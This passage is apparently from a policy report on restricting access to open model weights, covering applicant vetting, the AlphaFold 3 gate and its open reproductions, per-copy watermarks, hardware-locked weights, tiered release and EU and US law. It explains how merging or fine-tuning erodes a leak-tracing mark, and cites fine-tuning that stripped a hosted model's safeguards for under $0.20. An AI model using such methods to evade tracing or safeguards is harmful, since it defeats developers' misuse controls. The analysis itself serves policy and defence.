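Verifying identity, for instance with a passport, stops people from applying under invented names and stops banned users from returning under new ones. People who fear being traced would also have good reason to stay away. But a developer can't learn an applicant's intentions from a passport. Someone planning to misuse the model would pass if they had a clean record, and could otherwise ask somebody else to apply. Many legitimate users would also dislike sending identity documents to an AI company, and the study of age checks suggests that some would go elsewhere.

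An institution such as a university offers more security than an individual because it can discipline its staff, protect its computers and help the developer investigate a leak. Requiring applicants to be affiliated with one would keep out most people acting alone, including the self-taught programmer in Arkansas and the independent researchers who complained about Meta's refusals.

Checking applicants' work addresses would not keep out institutions that themselves want to misuse a model. The people who built ChatBIT for China's military included researchers at institutes and universities, who could presumably have given genuine work addresses. To exclude such projects, a developer has to decide which institutions it trusts, which is much harder than confirming that they exist.

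Careful checks also take time. If each application took half an hour, the 150,000 requests Meta received in Llama 2's first week would have taken 75,000 hours, a week's work for 1,875 full-time staff. The 4,500 requests for OPT-175B would have taken one person about a year. Serious vetting is therefore practical only if few people want the model or the developer rules out most applicants before reading their applications.

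Approving fewer people also makes a leak less likely, but it denies the model to almost everyone who could have used it well.

### Forbidding redistribution

These checks accomplish little if recipients can legally post the weights, as they can with Llama. Forbidding redistribution would stop companies like Unsloth, which supply the most convenient ungated copies and have a reputation to protect, though it would not stop an anonymous leaker. A ban would also strengthen the developer's case when it asks a host to delete a copy.

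The ban on reposting usually covers derivatives too, so legitimate researchers who improve a model can't share the improved version, and other people can't easily check their results. A developer that is serious about limiting access should probably accept this drawback before it pays for passport checks, since vetting applicants for a file that anyone may repost is mostly wasted effort.

### AlphaFold 3

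AlphaFold 3 is a good test of these measures because Google combines several of them. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company with the same parent, published the model in May 2024 without its code or weights, so researchers could use it only through a public server. More than 1,000 scientists signed a protest letter, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*. In Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, computational biologist Stephanie Wankowicz says such a product is hard to evaluate without seeing "the raw information".

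The developers soon promised to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. Researchers have been able to apply for the weights since November 2024.

#### Who can get the weights

Google DeepMind alone decides who gets the weights. To be eligible, a person must belong to a non-commercial organisation, such as a university, research institute, charity, news organisation or government body. The request form asks for the applicant's name, country, organisation, work email address and Google account. Applicants must also link to a website that confirms the organisation exists.

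Boston University describes another question, about whether the applicant will give colleagues access, and tells its researchers to answer no. Neither page of questions covers the applicant's plans for the model. Google therefore checks institutions more closely than Meta does, but it doesn't appear to check intended uses.

Recipients may not use the weights commercially, share them outside their organisation, or train a similar model on AlphaFold 3's predictions. The bans on commercial use and on training similar models protect the developers' business. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion article from the biochemists' society ASBMB, points out that DeepMind said it had worked with 50 experts to understand potential risks but never explicitly gave biosecurity as a reason for limiting access. DeepMind had given safety as a reason for withholding parts of AlphaMissense, an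 earlier model for studying rare genetic diseases. Google probably gates AlphaFold 3 mainly for commercial reasons, but the case can still show whether a strict gate limits who obtains a model.

#### No known leak, but many reproductions

No public leak of AlphaFold 3's weights has become widely known in the two years since Google began distributing them. The ban on redistribution also seems to restrain people who could easily break it. *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package* offers seven similar models on Hugging Face but says AlphaFold 3's own weights "are not here and will not be".

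Other groups trained those seven models as their own versions of AlphaFold 3 and published the weights without Google's restrictions, so the gate achieved less than its record suggests.

The best-known early version is Boltz-1. MIT News' *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures* describes it as a response to the limits on AlphaFold 3. Boltz-1's makers reported in MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing Boltz-1* that it was as accurate as AlphaFold 3. Other versions came from the Chinese company ByteDance, whose Protenix is among the seven models in the package, and from the OpenFold Consortium, a group of academic and industry researchers.

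| Model | Developer | Release | Licence | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | Before Boltz-1 | Apache 2.0 | Similar to AlphaFold 3 |
| Boltz-1 | MIT | By December 2024 | MIT | Similar to AlphaFold 3 |
| Protenix | ByteDance | Version 2 by November 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Version 2 close to AlphaFold 3 on one short protein |
| OpenFold3 | OpenFold Consortium | Preview in October 2025, major update in March 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Competitive on most types of prediction |

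Some of this evidence is indirect, because MIT Jameel Clinic compared Boltz-1 with Chai-1 rather than with AlphaFold 3. On one test of how proteins fit together, Boltz-1 succeeded in 83% of cases and Chai-1 in 76%. Boltz-1's developers inferred from such results that it also matched AlphaFold 3. The OpenFold Consortium likewise ran its own comparison.

The package of seven models includes a direct comparison on one short protein. Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, predicted the structure with an average error of 0.52 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), compared with 0.61 for AlphaFold 3. One easy protein isn't enough to show which model is better, but it would be hard to argue that AlphaFold 3 still has an important lead.

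G − S had fallen close to zero within weeks of Google's release of the weights. The gate may have kept AlphaFold 3 from people Google didn't approve, but it couldn't keep them from getting a model that did nearly the same work. Google had published the method in *Nature*, and several groups had the data and computing power to use it. A gate on weights should stay effective longer when the method is secret or training costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

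Because of the reproductions, the absence of a leak is also weaker evidence that Google's restrictions worked. A scientist who wanted an AlphaFold 3-type model for a company could download Boltz-1 legally instead of asking a friend at a university to break Google's terms, so few people had much reason to leak the original.

#### What the gate costs researchers

Universities have interpreted Google's terms differently. The University of Hong Kong requires each user to request and download a personal copy. ICER, a research computing centre at Michigan State University, lets people apply to use an institutional copy. Monash University in Australia doesn't supply the weights, and recommends legal advice for projects that might have commercial interests.

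The ban on sharing also affects people who improve the model. *Blitz* (2026) presents a way to make both AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 run faster, along with a plan to publish the improved weights for Boltz-2 but not for AlphaFold 3. Other researchers must therefore first get the original AlphaFold 3 weights from Google. Over time, such restrictions probably push method development towards ungated models.

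According to Google's *AlphaFold 3* instructions, the code now has a more permissive licence, Apache 2.0, although the request form still describes the code as non-commercial. The maker of the seven-model package converted the other models' weights to run in a version of that code, so people without Google's approval can use much of AlphaFold 3's software with those weights.

### Other biological models

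Google also restricts AlphaGenome, a model for studying DNA, by providing the weights to organisations at its sole discretion under the *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*. EvolutionaryScale's *Community License Agreement* limits its open ESM-3 protein model to non-commercial organisations. Both companies distinguish between commercial and non-commercial users, which is a poor way to separate safe users from dangerous ones. A pharmaceutical company may have better security than a university, and someone planning a biological attack may have no commercial aim.

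Gates are rare among the models closest to AlphaFold 3. Of the eight models discussed here (AlphaFold 3 and the seven in the package), only AlphaFold 3 requires an application. This count understates how common gating is among biological models, because the package could include only models whose licences allow redistribution.

Özcan and colleagues propose a safer form of access for some advanced models, based on two biomedical databases, dbGaP in the United States and the UK Biobank. Both provide sensitive genetic and health records only to trusted researchers, who must follow security rules. A developer could similarly let only credentialed researchers download a model that is scientifically valuable but exceeds a safety threshold.

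The comparison has an important weakness, because other laboratories can't reproduce patient records that a repository withholds, but several reproduced AlphaFold 3. Managed access makes more sense for a model trained on dangerous data that few people have.

It is also unclear which models most need gating. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on biological misuse. The US National Academies of Sciences focused on specialised design tools and found that they couldn't yet produce a pandemic-level pathogen on their own. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, focused on general language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert performance in biology. Both organisations thought an attacker would still need considerable expertise. These findings date from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved a great deal since. If RAND's concern is more urgent, gating protein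 models but not the strongest language models would protect against the lesser danger.

### Marking each copy

A developer can try to make leaks traceable by giving each recipient a slightly different file. Google puts a unique identifier in each AlphaFold 3 weights file and links it to the recipient's application. It may keep records of the application and download for an extended period. If one of these files appeared on a torrent site, Google could read the identifier and look up who had received that copy.

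Google doesn't explain where in the file the identifier is. If it is a label stored next to the weights, someone might lose it by accident when converting the model to another format. A mark in the weights would be harder to lose.

#### How a mark in the weights works

Suppose a developer chooses n of the model's weights to carry the mark. For each recipient i, it generates a secret random pattern sᵢ, made up of n values that are each +1 or −1. It multiplies the pattern by a tiny number ε and adds the result to the chosen weights w. The recipient gets

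w + εsᵢ

The change should be too small to affect the model noticeably. When a copy leaks, the developer subtracts the original weights from the leaked ones and compares the difference with every recipient's pattern. The score for recipient i is the average, over the n weights, of

sᵢ × (leaked weight − original weight)

This averages ε for the recipient whose copy leaked. It is close to zero for everyone else because two random patterns disagree about as often as they agree.

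Fine-tuning makes the mark harder to see by changing the weights further. If it changes each one by a typical amount σ, in directions unrelated to the pattern, the score has a random error of about σ/√n. The mark's strength, measured in these errors, is

ε√n / σ

With a million marked weights and a mark one-hundredth the size of the fine-tuning changes, the strength is 0.01 × 1,000, or 10. If the developer accuses only recipients who score above 5, the chance of accusing anyone innocent among 1,000 recipients is less than 1 in 3,000.

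Merging is more damaging. Averaging the leaked model equally with an unmarked one halves the mark. Its strength could fall from 10 to 5, giving the developer only about an even chance of reaching the threshold. Recipients who compare their copies can see that the files differ, and combining several copies weakens every recipient's mark. The developer can compensate by marking more weights, but strength grows only with the square root of the number marked, so a mark ten times as strong needs a hundred times as many weights.

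#### How far to trust a mark

These calculations assume that the changes are unrelated to the mark. That is reasonable for someone who fine-tunes a leaked model to write better stories, but not for a skilled leaker trying to hide. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that people can still circumvent current tracing and watermarking techniques. Gomes (2026) likewise notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that sophisticated attackers often defeat existing software defences. Neither work gives a survival rate for recipient marks, so a developer would be unwise to rely on such a mark against a determined leaker.

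Marks should work better as a deterrent. A postdoctoral researcher who wants to share a model with a friend may reconsider if being traced could end their career. If Mistral's early customers had known that each copy was traceable, the employee who posted miqu might have hesitated. But if a spy agency steals a copy and keeps it private, the developer has nothing to check for marks.

Even a successful trace identifies only who received the copy, and that recipient may not have leaked it. If a computing centre has one institutional copy, hundreds of people may have had access to it. The University of Hong Kong's personal copies would narrow the search, but a thief could still have taken the file from an innocent researcher's computer. A developer that always punished the named recipient would discourage careful people from applying.

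Marking each copy may also make science slightly harder to reproduce. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (Pazienza, 2026) identifies the AlphaFold 3 weights it used by their hash. If each recipient's file contains a different identifier, its hash should differ too, so another researcher couldn't use the published hash to confirm that they have the same weights.

A mark within the weights might alter some results. Pazienza found that moving AlphaFold 3 from one generation of Google's chips to another changed which structure it ranked first in 18% of 300 predictions, because of tiny differences in arithmetic. The structures themselves barely changed, and the answer switched between correct and incorrect in fewer than 4% of predictions. Small changes to the weights could have a similar effect, so a developer should test marked copies before distributing them.

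### Locking weights to approved hardware

A more ambitious measure is to make a copied file useless. The developer encrypts the weights and releases the key only to machines it has approved. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that runs AI inside protected hardware, published a standard for this called Weight Custody Manifest. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes how it works:

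1. The developer encrypts the weights and signs a list of conditions that a machine must meet.
2. The program that will run the model asks a key broker, a service that holds the decryption key, for a single-use challenge.
3. The machine's processor, and its graphics chip if required, produces signed evidence of which hardware and software are running. The evidence includes the challenge, so nobody can reuse an old answer.
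4. The broker checks the signatures, whether anyone has revoked the certificates, and whether the evidence is fresh.
5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the key so that only that program can open it. Otherwise it sends no key.

The developer can withdraw access later if the conditions change. It could presumably also approve only software that includes filters or records use. That would let it restrict who has the file and also, unlike a registration form, what an approved recipient does with it.

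#### What the public demonstration tests

OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 processor and on separate AMD and Intel servers. The public can try only a much more limited demonstration, which runs the broker and the model's program together as one ordinary piece of software, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key.

OPAQUE also provides 91 tests, which use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the graphics chip. Passing them shows that the standard's logic works as written. A developer would still have to test the hardware it plans to use before trusting that hardware with valuable weights.

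#### What a lock leaves open

Someone with physical access to a machine may be able to extract its secret signing key. Pogorelec notes that researchers have documented physical attacks on chips of this type, and that no one can tell from a valid signature whether the key has been stolen. An attacker who used a stolen key to obtain readable weights could post them like any other leak. A developer that locks its weights therefore still has a reason to approve few recipients, particularly if the recipients keep the machines in their own buildings.

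A lock also makes the model harder to use. Users need suitable hardware and a connection to the broker whenever they request a key. Someone with a gaming computer probably couldn't use the model, and a researcher couldn't examine or change individual weights unless the approved software allowed it.

Many existing protections also cover only a computer's main processor. Gomes cites tests of DeepSeek models in which graphics processors were on average 12 times as fast as main processors. OPAQUE's trial on the H100 suggests that protected graphics chips are becoming practical, but most hardware in use will lack these protections for years.

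### Proposals for tiered release

Strict measures would be excessive for most models, so several researchers propose reserving them for the most dangerous ones. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, would keep most models openly downloadable. They would release models above a defined safety threshold only to verified researchers, or keep them in a sandbox, where people can experiment with a model without receiving its weights.

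They want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity. They also admit that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release. In a later article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, they write that applying the rules of medical databases to AI "would require careful new design".

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, offer a more formal version with three tiers.

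| Tier | Intended use | Who gets access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Learning | Education and training | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
| 2. Exploration | Research and development | Identified users, with stricter checks for more capable models | Open or gated |
| 3. Frontier | The most capable systems and highest-stakes work | Vetted organisations, with full records of use | Not publicly downloadable |

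They would rate each system from 1 to 3 on four criteria: its capability, how independently it can act, how serious the consequences could be in its field, and its intended use and demonstrated safety. The highest rating determines the tier:

T = max(capability, autonomy, domain, usage and safety)

For example, a model with ratings of 2, 1, 3 and 1 would be in Tier 3. A developer couldn't escape the strict rules by describing a dangerous model as educational. Toh and Jain propose that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, certify the ratings, because developers have a conflict of interest when they rate their own models.

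Toh and Jain's rule is appealingly cautious, but the autonomy rating is hard to apply to weights. Anyone who downloads a Tier 1 or 2 model can connect it to tools and let it act for hours, as they recognise when they discuss derivatives. A body rating downloadable weights would have to consider what the model could do with the most capable software someone might build around it, not how the developer released it.

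The framework also doesn't stop people from using ungated substitutes. If Z.ai or Moonshot AI publishes a Tier 3 model without a gate, vetting researchers who want an equally capable American model achieves little. Toh and Jain accept that weights leak and that some developers will publish regardless. They claim only that tiers would make the spread of frontier models slower and more expensive, which is more plausible than claiming that tiers could prevent it.

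Such a system would also cost money to run. Özcan and colleagues mention continuing investment, monitoring and infrastructure, and suggest that developers who support openness should be ready to pay for them. Companies that release weights to attract users have little commercial reason to pay voluntarily.

### Gomes's objection

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting weights without providing a supervised alternative can leave regulators knowing less about who uses powerful models. People who can't get a model legitimately may use unofficial copies, depend on foreign cloud companies, or choose developers in countries with weaker oversight.

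Much of the evidence concerns other restrictions. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors despite US export controls. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. These cases show that people evade rules when they badly want something, but not how much more widely the processors and tools would have been used without the rules, so they can't establish that restriction did more harm than good.

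AlphaFold 3 is a closer test, and it supports part of the argument. Google's restrictions helped motivate researchers to build models that anyone can download, and Google can't see what people do with those. But this happened in public, through well-known universities and companies, and it benefited legitimate scientists. Google had offered a public server as a supervised alternative, but it didn't satisfy researchers who wanted to run or modify the model themselves. A supervised alternative keeps people from turning to unrestricted models only if it meets most of the needs that led them to want the weights.

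The objection is strongest when a model has good substitutes, because gating it prevents little misuse and sends people to models with even less oversight. The objection is much weaker for a model with a rare and dangerous ability, since there may be no comparable model for several months. Gomes concedes that access limits can reduce real risks in such extreme cases. The tiered proposals also include supervised alternatives, so they already meet part of the condition.

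Gomes would prefer governments to place controls in AI chips and distribute weights widely. Chips would keep signed records of large training runs, and operators would have to confirm regularly that they were following the rules. The most capable models would run only on approved machines, to prevent unauthorised copying. This last rule is hard to reconcile with wide distribution, because a model that nobody can copy without permission is restricted, however many people receive it. The difference between Gomes and the supporters of tiers is therefore smaller than it appears, and is mainly about whether to control the file or the machine.

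A government could abuse controls on machines to shut down research it disliked or to favour certain companies. Gomes recommends requiring several parties to approve each restriction, publishing records of every action, and making the rules expire unless renewed. No international body has the authority to run such a system today, and older chips would remain outside it for years.

### When hosted access is better

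A release stops being open-weight when ordinary members of the public can't get usable weights even if they apply honestly. A release with a form that accepts nearly everyone is still open-weight, but AlphaFold 3 isn't, because Google's rules exclude anyone not affiliated with a non-commercial institution. Hardware-locked models wouldn't be open-weight either, because anyone could download the encrypted file but nobody could run or alter the model without the developer's permission.

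Beyond that point, the developer has already given up many of the benefits of open weights, and hosted access is often simpler. Using either a locked model or a hosted one requires the developer's continued approval. But a developer that hosts its model doesn't have to protect hundreds of copies in other people's buildings, and it can still correct flaws and watch for misuse.

A company that hosts a model still has to supervise its users. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of one of OpenAI's hosted models by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. A host can cancel the account of anyone it catches doing this. It can also choose not to offer fine-tuning, though that would make the service less useful to researchers.

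Some work does require the weights. A hospital may not be allowed to send patient records to another company, and a scientist studying how a model works needs to see its internal numbers. Hosting also favours people in rich countries. According to a count cited by Gomes, only 30 countries have public cloud centres that offer graphics processors, so a laboratory elsewhere would have to send its data abroad.

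If only a few users need the weights of a dangerous model, the most sensible arrangement is probably to host the model for most people and give marked copies of the weights to a small number of vetted institutions, which are barred from redistributing them. If thousands of people need the weights, no combination of these measures is likely to keep them private for long. The developer then has to decide whether the model is safe enough for anyone to have.

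## How law treats gated and ungated releases

A strict gate can create legal duties that a developer would avoid by publishing the same weights for everyone. In the European Union, a developer can lose an exemption by restricting who can get a model or how they can use it. US export rules don't cover published weights, but they can cover weights available only to selected people.

### The EU's open-source exemption

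The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever the developers are based. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model generally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and took more than 10^23 computing operations to train. That amount of computation is typical for a model with about a billion weights, so the duties extend to models small enough to run on a laptop.

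All these developers must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. Unless they qualify for the open-source exemption, they must also:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give documentation to companies that build the model into their products
- appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere.

To qualify under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer must use a free and open-source licence and publish the model's weights, architecture and information about how to use it. Several of the guidelines' conditions concern gates or the terms that come with them.

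| Restriction | Compatible with the exemption? |
|---|---|
| Verifying users for safety or security | Yes, if it doesn't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin |
| Requiring personal data for any other purpose | No |
| Charging for the download | No |
| Free academic use but paid commercial use | No |
| Non-commercial or research use only | No |
| No redistribution | No |
| Extra licence above a certain number of users | No |
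| Ban on uses that pose a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights | Yes, if it is proportionate and based on objective criteria |

#### When a registration form counts as payment

The rule on personal data matters most for registration gates. The European Commission (2025) treats a demand for personal data like a demand for money, unless the developer uses the data strictly for the security of the model and gains nothing commercially. Even Hugging Face's simplest gate gives the developer users' email addresses. A developer that kept these addresses only to trace leaks could probably keep the exemption, but would lose it by passing them to its sales staff.

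This is a sensible way to separate gates meant to limit misuse from gates meant to find customers, but it will be hard to apply. The registration forms can look identical, so the Commission would have to find out what the developer does with the answers.

For most of the gated models discussed so far, the form hardly matters because the licence already disqualifies them. Llama's licence has a threshold of 700 million users, and FLUX.2 dev is for non-commercial use only. Some ungated models are also disqualified by their licences. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but large hosting businesses need a separate agreement with Moonshot AI. A model with an Apache 2.0 licence could qualify even if users had to verify their identity first.

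Serious vetting makes it harder for a developer to qualify for the exemption. The Commission interprets access as the right of "anyone interested" to obtain the model, so a developer that admits only selected institutions doesn't qualify. Banning redistribution also disqualifies the developer, but vetting achieves little without such a ban.

#### The most capable models

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, meaning those whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission presumes this of any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train, though the developer can argue otherwise. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B. Developers of models with systemic risk have all the ordinary duties and must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

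A developer therefore loses no exemption by putting one of these models behind a strict gate. Vetting might help the developer show that it has reduced the risks, although the Commission doesn't list a gate among the required measures. EU law discourages strict vetting mainly for less capable models, which usually need it least.

Specialised models may be an exception, because a small model could have one dangerous skill without matching the most advanced models overall. But many specialised models, probably including AlphaFold 3, aren't general-purpose, so their developers don't have these duties.

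#### Copies and enforcement

The rules impose few obligations on people who post ungated copies. Someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Compressing Llama or fine-tuning it on a few thousand examples takes far less.

The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the AI Act, but they aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission has been able to fine breaches of these duties since 2 August 2026, but providers of models released before August 2025, such as Llama 4 and Gemma 3, have until August 2027 to comply.

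Many smaller publishers may misunderstand the exemption. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), a study of Hugging Face pages, suggests that some publishers don't report on compliance because they assume the exemption covers them, but posting a model on Hugging Face isn't enough to qualify. The study doesn't establish how many publishers make this assumption. It found that those who mention the Act often claim compliance in a couple of sentences without explaining how they achieved it.

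### When US export rules count weights as published

The US Commerce Department's export rules restrict what people may send abroad. They can also restrict what people give to foreigners inside the United States, because Commerce treats this as an export to the recipient's home country. The rules don't apply to published technology or software, with exceptions for some encryption software and for files used to make firearms.

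The US export regulation *§ 734.7 Published* (eCFR) treats material as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". This can be done by posting it on a public website or by offering a subscription to any individual who wants to "obtain or purchase" the information, so charging a fee doesn't in itself prevent publication. US export law is more lenient about fees than the EU exemption.

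The definition doesn't mention AI models or registration forms. Applied to the main kinds of release, it seems to give these results:

| Release | Published? |
|---|---|
| No gate, redistribution allowed | Yes |
| Automatic approval, redistribution allowed | Probably |
| Manual approval, redistribution allowed | Unclear |
| Redistribution forbidden | Probably not |

When approval is automatic, anyone who wants the weights can get them, much as with an open subscription. Some organisations may be more cautious. The University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)* gives the example of a website "with no access controls", and a login is an access control. But this is one of several examples, and the regulation itself does not require a website to have no access controls.

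Manual approval is harder to classify because the developer can refuse members of the public. With Llama, people can get the weights from legal ungated copies even if Meta rejects their requests. A lawyer might still ask whether the duty to pass on Meta's terms counts as a restriction on dissemination.

Under the export rules, forbidding redistribution matters more than requiring registration. A developer that gave weights to 20 vetted laboratories and barred them from sharing the file would probably remain subject to the rules. It would have to check whether it needed a licence, which depends on the item, the destination and the recipient. It could post the same file publicly without checking, even though hostile governments could then download it. The definition of publication doesn't specify who has to make the material public, so it is unclear whether a leak would count.

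#### The order against Anthropic

Export controls could require a gate to verify each user's nationality. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a June 2026 order in which Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone. The government later reversed the order.

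Anthropic offered these models only as a hosted service. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this made the order legally doubtful, because users received the models' answers but not the underlying technology. Sending someone the weights probably does transfer that technology, so Commerce would have a stronger case against a developer that distributed unpublished weights to foreigners.

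Such a developer would need a much better gate than Meta's, which asks for a country but not for proof of citizenship. A French citizen living in Texas could truthfully give the United States as their country. Although the order is meant to keep the model from foreigners, the developer might instead escape it by dropping the gate and letting anyone redistribute the weights, because the rules don't cover published weights.

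The order also did not restrict substitute models. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day under a permissive licence and advertised that companies anywhere could download it.

### The January 2025 rule on model weights

The Biden administration tried to control the weights of certain advanced closed models directly, by adding an export control in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). According to the law firm King & Spalding, the rule excluded open-weight models and closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

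The rule also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to divert a weaker closed model when they could download a better one. By the same reasoning, nobody would bother to get around a model's registration requirement when they could download a better substitute without registering.

Excluding open weights from the controls gave developers a reason to publish. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* called the exclusion an "escape hatch" and predicted that countries facing the controls would put more effort into open models. A developer might have needed a licence to share weights with a few trusted partners abroad, but would not have needed one to publish them openly.

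The rule never had much practical effect. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. Two days before that deadline, Commerce announced that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. Harvard Law Review describes the rule as rescinded, but the law firm Pillsbury says that Commerce announced a planned rescission in a press release and then did not enforce the rule, leaving companies to judge the risk for themselves. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO to determine whether the press release was itself a rule. In practice, developers face no general US export control aimed at model weights.

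Congress hasn't passed a law setting conditions on who may download weights. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) says that the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights, and that China benefits from this. The claim about legal tools may be slightly too strong, because the US Treasury Secretary had already raised the possibility of sanctions in July.

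### The debate after Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several combined benchmarks, according to *China* (2026), a briefing by the risk consultancy AKE. An open-weight Chinese model was now nearly as good as the best closed American models, and officials in Washington began discussing restrictions.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could sanction Chinese developers of open-weight models. It also reports that the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List the year before. In July, Uren thought some additions seemed certain.

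An Entity List designation or sanctions would probably not stop downloads. The Entity List mainly restricts what people send to a listed company, but someone who downloads Kimi K3 receives something from its developer. SiliconANGLE nevertheless describes a listing as an effective ban on using the models without a licence, perhaps because American companies would avoid dealing with a listed developer. Sanctions could cover more kinds of dealing, but the main sanctions statute bars controls on "informational materials". Someone challenging a ban could argue that published weights qualify.

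Part of the case for restrictions concerned how Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, rather than how people might misuse it. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused the company of training the model on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation. SiliconANGLE notes that there was no evidence of training on Mythos. Even if the accusation were true, gating the download would not address it.

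Technology companies responded with the open letter mentioned earlier. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, compares open weights to the open-source software that supports most of the internet. CEPA, a think tank, lists Nvidia, Dell, IBM and Hugging Face among the first signatories. The signatories wanted the government to deal with unlawful copying through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" instead of broad restrictions on distillation.

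Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company statement that Anthropic had never advocated one and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He preferred to restrict exports of powerful chips, prevent large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed.

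The statement leaves open what should happen when an open-weight model fails a test. If the developer may publish it anyway, the test is only a warning. If not, the government needs a way to keep at least that model's weights from the public.

### Would a ban keep dangerous models from most people?

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, accepts that consequence. The Trump administration's voluntary safety review of AI models apparently excluded open-weight ones. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the review to include them and Congress to make it mandatory. The government would ban models that failed and leave other open-weight models legal.

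MacCarthy argues that a ban on dangerous open models could work because most people depend on companies that US law can reach. They download models from hosts such as Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft. If these companies had to drop a model, people could get it only through underground channels, which ordinary companies and users would avoid. MacCarthy compares the ban to gun control, which governments enforce even though some criminals still get guns.

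The main reply comes from the AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes. Peng argues that people share published weights around the world "in minutes", so a US ban would bind American companies and researchers while bad actors abroad downloaded the model anyway. An article in Just Security makes a similar objection to export controls on open models, predicting that the controls would be porous and disrupt innovation. It recommends choosing how to release each model according to that model's risks.

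Voluntary removals by hosts support part of each argument. Copies survived in every prominent case, as Peng would expect. But Civitai's removals made many models of real people much harder to find, and a legal duty on all American hosts should have a stronger effect. So MacCarthy is probably right about casual misusers, though determined ones could use a torrent or a foreign host.

A model's size also affects who can use it. Downloading Kimi K3 on a 100-megabit-per-second home connection would take about 35 hours, and hardly anyone could run it at home. Restrictions on cloud companies would therefore put it out of most people's reach, but they would do little to limit access to a model small enough to run on a laptop.

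How well a ban works depends largely on whether the government acts before or after publication. If an American developer had to pass a review before publishing a model, nobody outside the company would have a copy to share if the government refused approval. A Chinese developer can publish without US approval, so a US ban would begin after people had made copies. MacCarthy acknowledges that foreign companies and servers are the real enforcement problem and proposes cooperation with China on narrow shared dangers, such as biological weapons. MacCarthy thinks requiring every model sold in the United States to pass the review would give the US government leverage in those talks.

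Khawam agrees that developers lose control once they publish, but thinks export controls can still work if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. Without imposing a complete ban, the law could use hosts as a chokepoint by requiring them to verify everyone who downloads a dangerous model or any copy of it. This would fix one of the main weaknesses of current gates, which don't carry over to re-uploads, and researchers could keep their access. MacCarthy doesn't discuss this option. It would still fail against torrents and against hosts in countries without the rule.

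#### Restrictions from Beijing

China's government could restrict Chinese models much more effectively than the United States could, because it can act before the developers publish them. It hasn't settled on a policy. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for openness but also for "security and controllability" (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*).

China's Commerce Ministry had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The most restrictive option was to bar public release. Cheung and Wang expect a tiered system in which developers could release basic models freely, would need a security review before releasing frontier models, and would have to keep the most sensitive models inside China.

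In October, Beijing announced draft export controls. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes them as a potential shift away from China's long-standing support for open-weight models. Catherine Thorbecke's 2026 opinion article in The Straits Times, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets them as a sign that Beijing can stop the flow of models, though it isn't doing so now.

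Through such controls, Beijing could bring every leading Chinese developer into a gating agreement at once. The best ungated substitutes for new models would then be weaker, so gates on models from other countries, such as the United States, would prevent more misuse. People would still have the Chinese models already published, including Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Free speech and government licences

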